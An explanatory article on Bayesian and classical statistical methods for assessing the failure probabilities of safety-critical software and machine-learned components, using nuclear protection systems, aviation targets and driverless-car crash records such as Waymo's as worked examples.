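# Bayesian safety assurance for machine-learned systems: what probabilities of failure can and cannot establish

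## Failure probabilities, conditions of use and Bayesian updating

Bayesian safety assurance is the use of Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely a system is to fail dangerously and how confident an assessor can be in that estimate. The assessor starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure probability, based on earlier evidence, and updates it with results from testing or operation. Researchers applied these methods to conventional safety software, for example in nuclear protection systems, before extending them to systems with machine-learned parts, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

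Autonomous cars are the usual example. The robotaxi operator Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It publishes no comparison for deaths alone because the distance is still too short for a statistically significant result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the 2013 fatality rate of US human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have only about three deaths over Waymo's distance.

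Suppose a simpler, imaginary car has a learned perception system, has not been altered since testing began, and has driven 100 million miles without a fatality. The observed frequency of fatalities is zero, but zero is not a believable estimate of the chance of a fatality in the next mile. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would drive 100 million miles without a fatality about one time in three. The record is therefore strong evidence that the car is not ten times more dangerous than that driver, but hardly any evidence that it is not slightly more dangerous.

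### Why learned components make the question harder

Software does not wear out. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe it as pure design, so every failure results from a design fault, and a program that fails once on a given input will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Probability is still needed because nobody knows where the remaining faults are or when ordinary use will next trigger one.

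For conventional software, engineers can draw on much evidence besides the record of operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how engineers following ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, specify safety requirements for the software, verify each unit, and then test the integrated software. Even before the car is driven, each step gives some reason to expect few faults.

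A learned component lacks the complete specification that this chain starts from. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so developers supply labelled examples, and training adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its outputs fit them. The examples are at best an incomplete description of the problem (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*), and engineers have no explicit requirements to trace through to the implementation. Aviation regulators have run into the same difficulty. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that such explanations do not readily extend to a system that learned its task. An FAA research plan adds that current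 practice depends on tracing low-level requirements and on repeatable tests, an approach that is not feasible for many AI technologies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) holds that assessors cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it, so the data also need assurance.

The loss may be smaller than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2000 that little was known about how much the various assurance techniques improved reliability, even in heavily regulated industries. Cars also have parts that are not machine-learned. In their vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues point to safety subsystems with simple jobs, such as bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, which designers could build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. Even so, they conclude that assurance must rely more on operational testing than it did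 before. How much that testing can establish depends first on what is counted.

### Failures, demands and conditions of use

A system fails when it does not do what the situation requires, judged by a rule that the assessors fixed beforehand. For a system that acts only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, the natural measure is the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), which is the chance that the system fails on its next demand, for a demand drawn at random from its use. For systems in continuous control, the measure is the failure rate per hour. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites a required pfd of 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands, for the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and a required rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft flight control.

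For vehicles, the corresponding measure is the *probability of failure per mile* (pfm), which treats each mile of driving as a trial and a stated event as the failure. The event must be stated because the same car has a different pfm for each kind of event. Waymo's own figures give 0.67 injury crashes per million miles but only about 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse, and evidence that is enough to estimate the first rate fairly precisely may leave the second uncertain.

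The choice of what counts as a demand matters just as much. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre proposed by a car's main driving software and either allows it or intervenes. They treat every invocation as one demand. In their invented log of 50,000 invocations, the monitor makes four errors: two false positives, where it intervenes without need, and two false negatives, where it allows something dangerous. This gives a pfd of roughly 8 in 100,000. If only 100 of those invocations involved real danger, and only those were counted as demands, the pfd from the same log would be 2 in 100.

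Even counting the errors requires judgement. Once the monitor has braked the car, nobody can observe what would have happened without the braking. Assessors have to reconstruct it from recorded data, usually by simulation, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the result depends on the simulation model. Their statistical method treats the resulting labels as correct.

Reliability concerns failures of any sort, while safety concerns those that can lead to harm. A monitor that brakes for shadows, for example, is unreliable but may still be fairly safe. The same mathematics applies to both, as Zhao and colleagues note in the vehicle study, but safety-relevant failures are usually rarer and people want tighter bounds on them.

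Each of these probabilities applies to a system in a particular setting. Littlewood stresses that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much less dependable at one site than at another. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate and to which a safety claim applies, such as certain cities in dry weather below a certain speed. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution over the inputs or conditions that the system meets in use. Two taxi fleets with the same permitted streets and weather share an ODD, but if one works mostly at night, their profiles differ and their crash rates may too. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snowfall, with a mix of driving that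 largely follows where riders want to go, so it gives no direct evidence about driving on a motorway in a blizzard.

The operational profile is also what separates a classifier's test accuracy from its pfd. Zhao, Banks and colleagues write the error of a network in use as

pfd = Σ Op(x) · 1[the network's label for x is wrong],

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, Op(x) is the probability that x turns up in use, and the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Accuracy on a test set leaves out Op(x) and gives every test image equal weight. Imagine a detector that errs on 0.2% of daytime images and 1.8% of night images. On a test set split evenly between the two it is 99% accurate. In a fleet that drives 95% of the time by day its pfd is 0.28%; in one that drives 80% of the time at night it is 1.48%, five times as high, with nothing in the network changed. *CUBICS*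 (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, therefore keeps a separate failure probability for each type of situation, where a simpler model would have a single global figure.

A classifier's pfd also does not by itself establish how safe the car is. The formula gives the same weight to mistaking a van for a lorry as to mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. A wrong label on one camera image also need not lead to a wrong manoeuvre, since the next image arrives a fraction of a second later and other sensors and monitors back up the camera. Relating the pfd to the car's safety therefore takes an argument about the whole system, which belongs in an *assurance case*, also called a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Waymo, for instance, uses its safety case to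 argue that a release is safe enough before it goes on the road, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards.

### Updating a failure probability

Any estimate of this kind involves two sorts of uncertainty. Even someone who knew the car's pfm exactly could not predict which mile would bring the crash. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which lies in the world itself, and the pfm measures it. In practice nobody knows the pfm exactly, and this is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from our limited knowledge. Further driving reduces the epistemic uncertainty, but the pfm stays the same unless the car changes.

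Bayesian methods express the epistemic part as a probability distribution over the unknown failure probability, here called p. The distribution before the test results is the *prior*, and the distribution after them is the *posterior*. Calculating the posterior from the prior requires a model of how failures arise. The simplest model assumes that trials are *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that every mile or demand has the same failure probability and no trial influences another. Zhao and colleagues use this model for road testing as an acceptable approximation in many practical scenarios, but grant that it may not hold. It fits best when the system stays fixed after training, which the FAA calls learned AI, and fits badly when the system keeps adapting in operation, which the FAA calls learning AI. Waymo's total combines many software releases, so strictly it does not describe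 one system with one p.

Under this model the chance of a particular sequence of n trials with r failures is

p^r · (1 − p)^(n − r).

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this expression, for every possible value of p, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The multiplication is easiest when the prior belongs to the Beta family, whose members are proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1) for two positive numbers a and b. The exponents then simply add:

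prior Beta(a, b), with r failures in n trials, gives posterior Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

The posterior mean, (a + r)/(a + b + n), is the probability that the next trial fails. The parameters a and b act like failures and successes counted before testing began.

Suppose an assessor claims no prior knowledge of a monitor and so uses the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which spreads belief evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. If the monitor then handles 29 demands without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1, 30), and the probability that the monitor fails on the next demand is 1/31, or about 3.2%. The posterior probability that the pfd is at most 0.1 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 95.8%. The posterior probability that a claim is true is called the *Bayesian confidence* in the claim.

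Now suppose the thirtieth demand fails. The posterior becomes Beta(2, 30), the chance of failure on the next demand nearly doubles to 2/32, or 6.3%, and confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1 falls to 83%. A single failure matters less in a larger sample. The invented log of 50,000 invocations with four errors turns the uniform prior into Beta(5, 49,997), and its mean of about 1.0 in 10,000 is close to the raw frequency of 0.8 in 10,000.

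For the imaginary car, a uniform prior and 100 million miles without a fatality give a probability of about 1 in 100 million of a fatality in the next mile, close to the human figure. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which some regulatory guidance suggests, gives 1 in 200 million. Both priors are treated as neutral, yet the choice between them changes the result by a factor of two. The prior always has this sort of influence when the data contain no failures, so justifying it matters a great deal in safety work.

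### Two meanings of confidence

Engineers more often report *classical confidence*, which needs no prior. It is a property of a test, and 95% confidence in a bound means that a system worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A monitor with a pfd of exactly 0.1 handles 29 demands in a row without failure with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and a worse monitor does so less often. So 29 demands without a failure support a pfd bound of 0.1 with 95% classical confidence.

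The uniform prior gave 95.8% for the same bound and data. This is close to the classical figure because the two calculations differ by a single trial when testing is failure-free, as Zhao and colleagues found when they compared the uniform prior with a well-known classical analysis by the RAND Corporation. The two results still have "radically different meanings", in the words of the vehicle study, and a different prior makes the numbers diverge. Their closeness under the uniform prior makes it easy to misread a classical result as the probability that the system meets its target.

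Suppose the monitor comes from a supplier with a poor history. Of every 10,000 monitors it makes, 100 are fault-free, meaning that they have no design fault that could cause this failure, and the other 9,900 have a pfd of exactly 0.1. If every monitor is tested on the 29 demands, all 100 fault-free monitors pass, and so do about 466 of the others. About 566 monitors therefore pass, of which 100 are fault-free, so the probability that a monitor that has passed has a pfd below 0.1 is about 18%. If 9,000 of the 10,000 were fault-free instead, the same clean record would make that probability about 99.5%. Classical confidence is 95% in both cases because the test is the same.

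Both calculations are correct. The classical figure measures how hard it is for a bad system to pass the test, and a regulator can fix it in advance for every applicant without agreeing with any of them about prior beliefs. It does not give the probability that the monitor being tested is bad, which is what someone deciding whether to install it needs to know. The Bayesian figure gives that probability, provided that the supplier's history is known and the new monitor is similar enough to the earlier ones to be grouped with them.

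## How much failure-free testing can prove

The 29 demands in the monitor example come from a general rule. A system with failure probability p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and 95% classical confidence requires this to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, whereas every tenfold cut in p takes ten times as many.

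Suppose a reactor's protection system must have a probability of failure on demand below one in a thousand, and the regulator wants 99% confidence. The exact classical method then requires 4,603 demands without a failure. A Bayesian assessor who starts from the uniform prior needs 4,602, again one fewer. Testing on this scale is practical. Engineers at Sizewell B put the final version of the computer-based primary protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support this claim.

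If the program fails partway through testing, engineers normally have to remove the fault, and the repaired program is no longer the one they tested. Littlewood and Wright (1997) addressed this situation in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. A cautious tester could count the failure as though the repair had changed nothing, which would raise the requirement from 4,603 demands to about 6,600 in total, with no other failures among them.

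### Even odds of doubling a clean record

A bound on p does not tell an operator how long the system will keep working. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next trial succeeds after k clean ones is (k + 1)/(k + 2). If it does succeed, the chance for the trial after that is (k + 2)/(k + 3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels:

P(m more clean trials, given k clean trials) = (k + 1)/(k + m + 1).

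Setting m equal to k gives a probability of a little over one half, so the protection system with 4,602 failure-free demands has only about even odds of handling another 4,602 without a failure. The chance of no failure stays at 95% or above for only the next 242 demands, roughly a twentieth of the record. The same test gives 99% confidence that the pfd is below one in a thousand. These results are consistent because even a pfd of one in ten thousand would eventually produce a failure.

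Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for continuous operation. After t₀ hours without failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should assign probability t₀/(t₀ + t) to the system running a further t hours without failure. For even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion. Strong earlier evidence would improve the odds, but nearly all the confidence would have to come from that evidence. In one of their examples, the target is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasts only a thousand hours, so the observer essentially has to believe that the system meets the target before testing starts.

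### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the classical rule to cars. To show that it matches the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time of the study, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

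The test requires 275 million miles without a death, which even a safe car may not achieve. A car with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of passing, and a car with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about one time in four. After a death, the tester can continue but needs a longer record to reach the same conclusion. The requirements below assume that each death comes from a separate crash.

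| Deaths observed | Multiple of 1/p | Miles for 95% confidence of matching the 2013 human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.56 billion |

These multiples come from the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier mileage estimates, including RAND's, for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

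Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is small. RAND estimates that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and a car 20% safer would have about 44. That difference of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck at 95% confidence.

### The argument that the strictest targets are out of reach

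Two 1993 papers used this kind of arithmetic to argue that nobody can show, before a system goes into service, that complex software meets the strictest reliability targets. One was by Littlewood and Strigini, and the other was Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from NASA. The argument is that the target failure rates are so low that testing the finished program from the outside would take far too long to demonstrate them. Extrapolating from the debugging record does not shorten the testing enough. Running several versions side by side would help if they failed independently, but nobody can establish that they do.

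Littlewood and Strigini point out that the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is less arbitrary than it may look. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they do not accept that every computer needs such a strict target. Designers can add separate protection so that no single program has to be so reliable. Under UK nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

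Cars have an easier target than aircraft if they only need to match human drivers. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the 2013 death rate corresponds to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, roughly 270 times the aviation figure. Butler and Finelli define "ultrareliable" as a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour and say that testing for such rates is infeasible. The rate for human drivers is just above that threshold, though a car required to be ten times safer would fall below it.

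In their analysis of black-box testing, where testers see only inputs and outputs, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

These test times depend on how often the system receives an input. A flight-control computer receives about ten inputs a second, so the same target allows it a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If a system received one input a day and a test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli accept this but reply that such slow systems are not usually real-time systems and that judging each answer often takes longer than producing it. Their conclusion is therefore much stronger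 for continuous control than for a protection system that acts a few times a year.

Reliability-growth models also use the debugging record. Testers run a program until it fails, remove the fault and continue, and the model extrapolates from the times between failures. Butler and Finelli fitted a simple model to published data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. The trend may not continue that far, but only a far more favourable curve would change the conclusion.

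Littlewood and Strigini explain why testing and repairing a system improves its reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them removes less risk. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, a possibility that most reliability growth models don't include.

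The remaining hope was to use redundant versions of a program. Suppose three teams each write a version, the system runs all three once a second and takes a majority vote, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the probability that the voted system fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². In the best-known experiment on whether versions fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if they did.

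Versions of a system built by separate teams can fail together even if the teams never talk to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else, then each version fails on one input in a thousand. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on one in ten thousand.

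Redundancy still improves reliability, but a very large improvement is hard to prove. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) discusses Les Hatton's later analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, which found that a three-version majority vote was on average five to nine times more reliable than a single version. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. So although an experiment can refute independence where failures are common, it cannot confirm independence where they are extremely rare.

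### How well the argument has lasted

Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than test results. If a development method has produced n ultra-reliable systems in n attempts, an assessor with no other knowledge should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance that the next system misses its target is still one in twelve. Combining a good development record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but they expected only a modest gain. Evidence that a program has no relevant fault can raise confidence further, and it enters the calculation through the prior.

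In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier main conclusion but corrected a common misreading of it. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on what an assessor can establish, often a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle cannot detect a certain kind of failure, more tests of the same sort will never reveal it.

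Targets had also become stricter. The two authors cite 10⁻⁹ per demand for the protection system of a proposed UK reactor, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the whole protection system at Sizewell B. They would now put more emphasis on confidence in a claim, and on evidence that a program might have no faults.

Daniels and Tudor reply instead that the process aviation regulators use to approve software has been sufficient. Regulators check that developers have followed the demanding process set out in the standards DO-178B and DO-178C, and do not ask for a measured failure rate. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, no aircraft has been lost in passenger service because such software failed to implement its requirements correctly.

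This is good evidence about the process as a whole, and it comes from operation, which Littlewood and Strigini had always accepted as a way to learn that a system is reliable after it enters service. It is weaker evidence about any single system. Even if all 27,000 jets carried the same program and each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need about 37 years without a failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence. The count also excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe, as Daniels and Tudor say happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A learned component has no complete requirements, so a record that counts only departures from requirements provides little evidence about it.

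### "Proven in use"

Engineers often want to build a new safety function on software that already has a long history elsewhere. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, allows for such "proven in use" arguments. It grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Annex D of its Part 7, which is guidance and not a binding requirement, lists how much failure-free history each level needs. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give a table of their own. For systems that act on demand, the requirements at 95% confidence are:

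| Level | Required pfd | Clean demands, Annex D | Clean demands, Ladkin and Littlewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 30,000 |

Both columns follow the 3/p rule. The Annex D figures, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them, match the stricter end of each band, while Ladkin and Littlewood use the looser end. This choice can determine whether a system has enough evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. For continuous operation, that is three times what their table requires but a third of what Annex D lists.

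The main complaint in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) is that developers "put in the numbers" without checking that the formula applies. The formula needs independent and identically distributed trials, but an operating system carries information forward from startup to shutdown, so the natural trial is one whole run. If runs averaged 1,000 hours, the client's 100 million hours would amount to only 100,000 trials. Annex D nevertheless describes the approach as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems, which evidently surprised Ladkin.

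The new use must also present the same distribution of inputs as the old one. The log is a sample from that distribution, and a sample can support a prediction about inputs it does not contain. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore go too far when they take the requirement to mean that exactly the logged inputs must occur again, which they consider implausible. But their examples show why a close match between the distributions may not be close enough. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. If that combination never appears in the old records but occurs once in a thousand demands in the new use, it adds 10⁻³ to the pfd, which is enough by itself to rule out SIL 3.

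Hidden dependencies cause similar trouble. In one assessment, developers insisted that their software did not rely on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

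Ladkin and Littlewood also require that somebody notice every failure, including any masked by other failures. Some reactor protection systems satisfy the conditions about memory well, because they return to the same starting state after every demand. A frozen image classifier that labels each picture separately also has no memory. Driving software that tracks other vehicles over time does have memory, so using a car's log as evidence takes more justification than a count of miles.

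### What a driverless fleet's record supports

Large fleets have made this testing more practical. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March, and the total through June was 271.3 million, so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, the testing that RAND estimated would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years would take less than a year and a half.

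For frequent events the record is more than long enough. The reductions that Waymo publishes imply the following approximate counts.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

With 183 injury crashes, chance variation is only about 15% either way, far too little to explain the gap. An independent study also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

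Three serious crashes is a small count, but human drivers would have been expected to have 58, so the conclusion still holds. A 95% interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85% below 58. The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time.

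The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post whose author also wrote the book *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, warns against comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk conditions. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but cannot yet adjust for the time of day.

For deaths, 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million and exceeds the 250 million that the same formula gives for the higher US death rate of 2024. But both thresholds assume no deaths, and Waymo's figures do not separate fatal crashes from serious-injury crashes. Even a record without deaths would show only that the cars are probably no worse than the average American driver. The commonly used two-sided 95% interval would require about 338 million miles for the same comparison. The national average also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is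 a poor benchmark for city streets.

An assessor also cannot safely estimate the fall in deaths by applying the usual ratio of deaths to injuries, because the mix of crashes has changed. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Injury crashes at junctions are down by 96%. The fleet had nine head-on crashes with airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected, but these numbers are too small to show any difference. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence bears directly on deaths, but its strength depends on how realistic the simulation is.

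Frequent software changes are a harder obstacle than distance. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change restarts the count unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so a release in use for ten weeks would collect about 40 million. If nobody died in that time, the release's own record would support a claim that its death rate is at most 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate in the RAND study. At the fleet's present rate, the release would have about 27 injury crashes in those ten weeks, compared with about 150 for human drivers over the same distance.

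## Where prior beliefs come from and how far they decide the answer

An assessor can make a stronger safety claim for a software release than its own miles support only by relying on what they believed before the driving began.

The prior matters less as tests produce more failures. With a Beta(a, b) prior and r failures in n tests, the posterior mean is (a + r)/(a + b + n). Ten failures make the numerator 11 under the uniform prior and 10.5 under the Jeffreys prior, so the two estimates differ by only about 5%. With no failures, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, and the mean is close to a/n for large n. The estimate under the uniform prior is therefore about twice the estimate under the Jeffreys prior, whether n is a thousand or a billion. A Beta prior with a = 0.01 would give an estimate about a hundred times lower than the uniform prior, and further tests without failures would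 not reduce that ratio.

The choice of prior also changes how much testing an assessor asks for. An assessor who wants 95% Bayesian confidence that the pfd is below one in a thousand needs about 3,000 failure-free demands with the uniform prior and about 1,900 with the Jeffreys prior.

The uniform prior is pessimistic, although people call such priors "uninformative" because they seem to favour no particular value. An assessor who adopts it believes, before any testing, that the system will fail on half of all demands on average. They also give a 90% probability to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) above one in ten, and only a 0.1% probability to a pfd below one in a thousand. Hardly anyone believes this about software that a nuclear supplier has already inspected and tested.

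A uniform prior on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) can produce optimistic results because it places nearly all the initial belief on failure probabilities so high that a few tests would expose them. A few failure-free tests therefore remove most of that belief and leave the assessor confident. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares the uniform prior with the least favourable prior that assigns the same probabilities to three pfd ranges: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. For 99% confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands, the uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands and the least favourable prior requires 46,861. Other ranges and claims gave requirements between about 39,000 and 52,000. Assuming the uniform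 prior's smooth shape, for which the assessor has no evidence, therefore cuts the required testing by roughly nine tenths.

### What could justify a prior

Assessors of critical systems often informally combine experience of similar systems, evidence about the development process, testing and expert judgement, according to Littlewood and Wright in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*. Expert judgement is the hardest of these to check. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns the true probability of failure on demand of the good ones. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* adds that experts often underestimate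 the uncertainty in how a good development process affects a system.

A record of similar systems is a more objective source for a prior. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats development as a random draw from all the programs that a given process could produce for a given problem. An assessor could estimate what share of these programs has no faults from the service records of many of them, but could not observe it directly, because a program with a long clean record may still contain a fault that no demand has triggered. The assessor must also judge whether the new program is similar enough to the earlier ones for their record to apply.

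Part of this is easier for learned components, because a developer can train the same network a hundred times from different random starting points and test every copy. Doing the same with a hundred teams of programmers would be unaffordable. However, all the copies learn from the same data. If the data contain no wheelchair users at night, the copies may well all fail on them, and comparing the copies would not reveal the shared failure.

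Evidence about the development process is plentiful but hard to turn into a number. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini complained that users of the safety standard IEC 61508 still did not agree on what reliability follows from its recommended practices. Most of those practices aim to avoid faults, remove them or prove their absence, so Littlewood and Strigini regard them as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, not as evidence for any particular non-zero pfd. The stages of building a neural network aim instead to lower its error rate. In their framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues say that quantifying the link between most of these stages and the error rate is an open problem. They expect assessors to need expert judgement and a repository of networks developed in similar ways.

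Formal verification can prove that a conventional program meets its specification. The proof is worth less if the specification is wrong or the proving tool has a bug, so an assessor would like to know how often properties reported as proved turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody was collecting that figure. For neural networks, verifiers can prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to a particular image leave its label unchanged. A prior based on these proofs needs further assumptions about all the other images.

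Simulated testing is weaker evidence for a camera network than for a reactor's shutdown program. The shutdown program reads temperatures and pressures, which a test rig can reproduce closely, while the camera network is tested on rendered pictures. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the pictures are realistic enough for the results to count, and would put the mean probability of failure on demand at one in a thousand without those results. Even a billion simulated demands without a failure cannot bring the mean much below one in 10,000, because there is still a 10% chance, in the assessor's view, that the results don't count, and in that case the mean stays at one in a thousand.

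### The chance that a program has no relevant fault

Process evidence and proof bear mainly on whether faults exist, so an assessor can use them to set a prior probability of *fault-freeness*, q, which is the probability that the system has no design fault that could cause the failure in question. Much of the literature calls such a system "perfect", although it may still have faults that do not matter for safety.

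A fault-free system survives any number of demands, so q, the probability that the system is fault-free, is a lower limit on the chance that it completes a lifetime of any length without failure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues compare this with the probability of failure on demand (pfd) needed for the same confidence. For 99% confidence of no failure, the pfd must be about 10⁻⁴ over 100 demands, 10⁻⁵ over 1,000 and 10⁻⁶ over 10,000. A q of 99% is enough in all three cases. q also does not depend on the operational profile, provided that the new use involves the same range of demands and requires the same responses.

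A high q is not enough by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine 90% confidence that a piece of aircraft software has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. That would satisfy the wording of the US rule, under which such failures should not be expected in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. But if the remaining 10% is the chance of a fault that could crash one flight in a hundred, few people would accept the risk. The assessor also needs evidence from testing or operation, and Strigini and Povyakalo show how to combine it with q.

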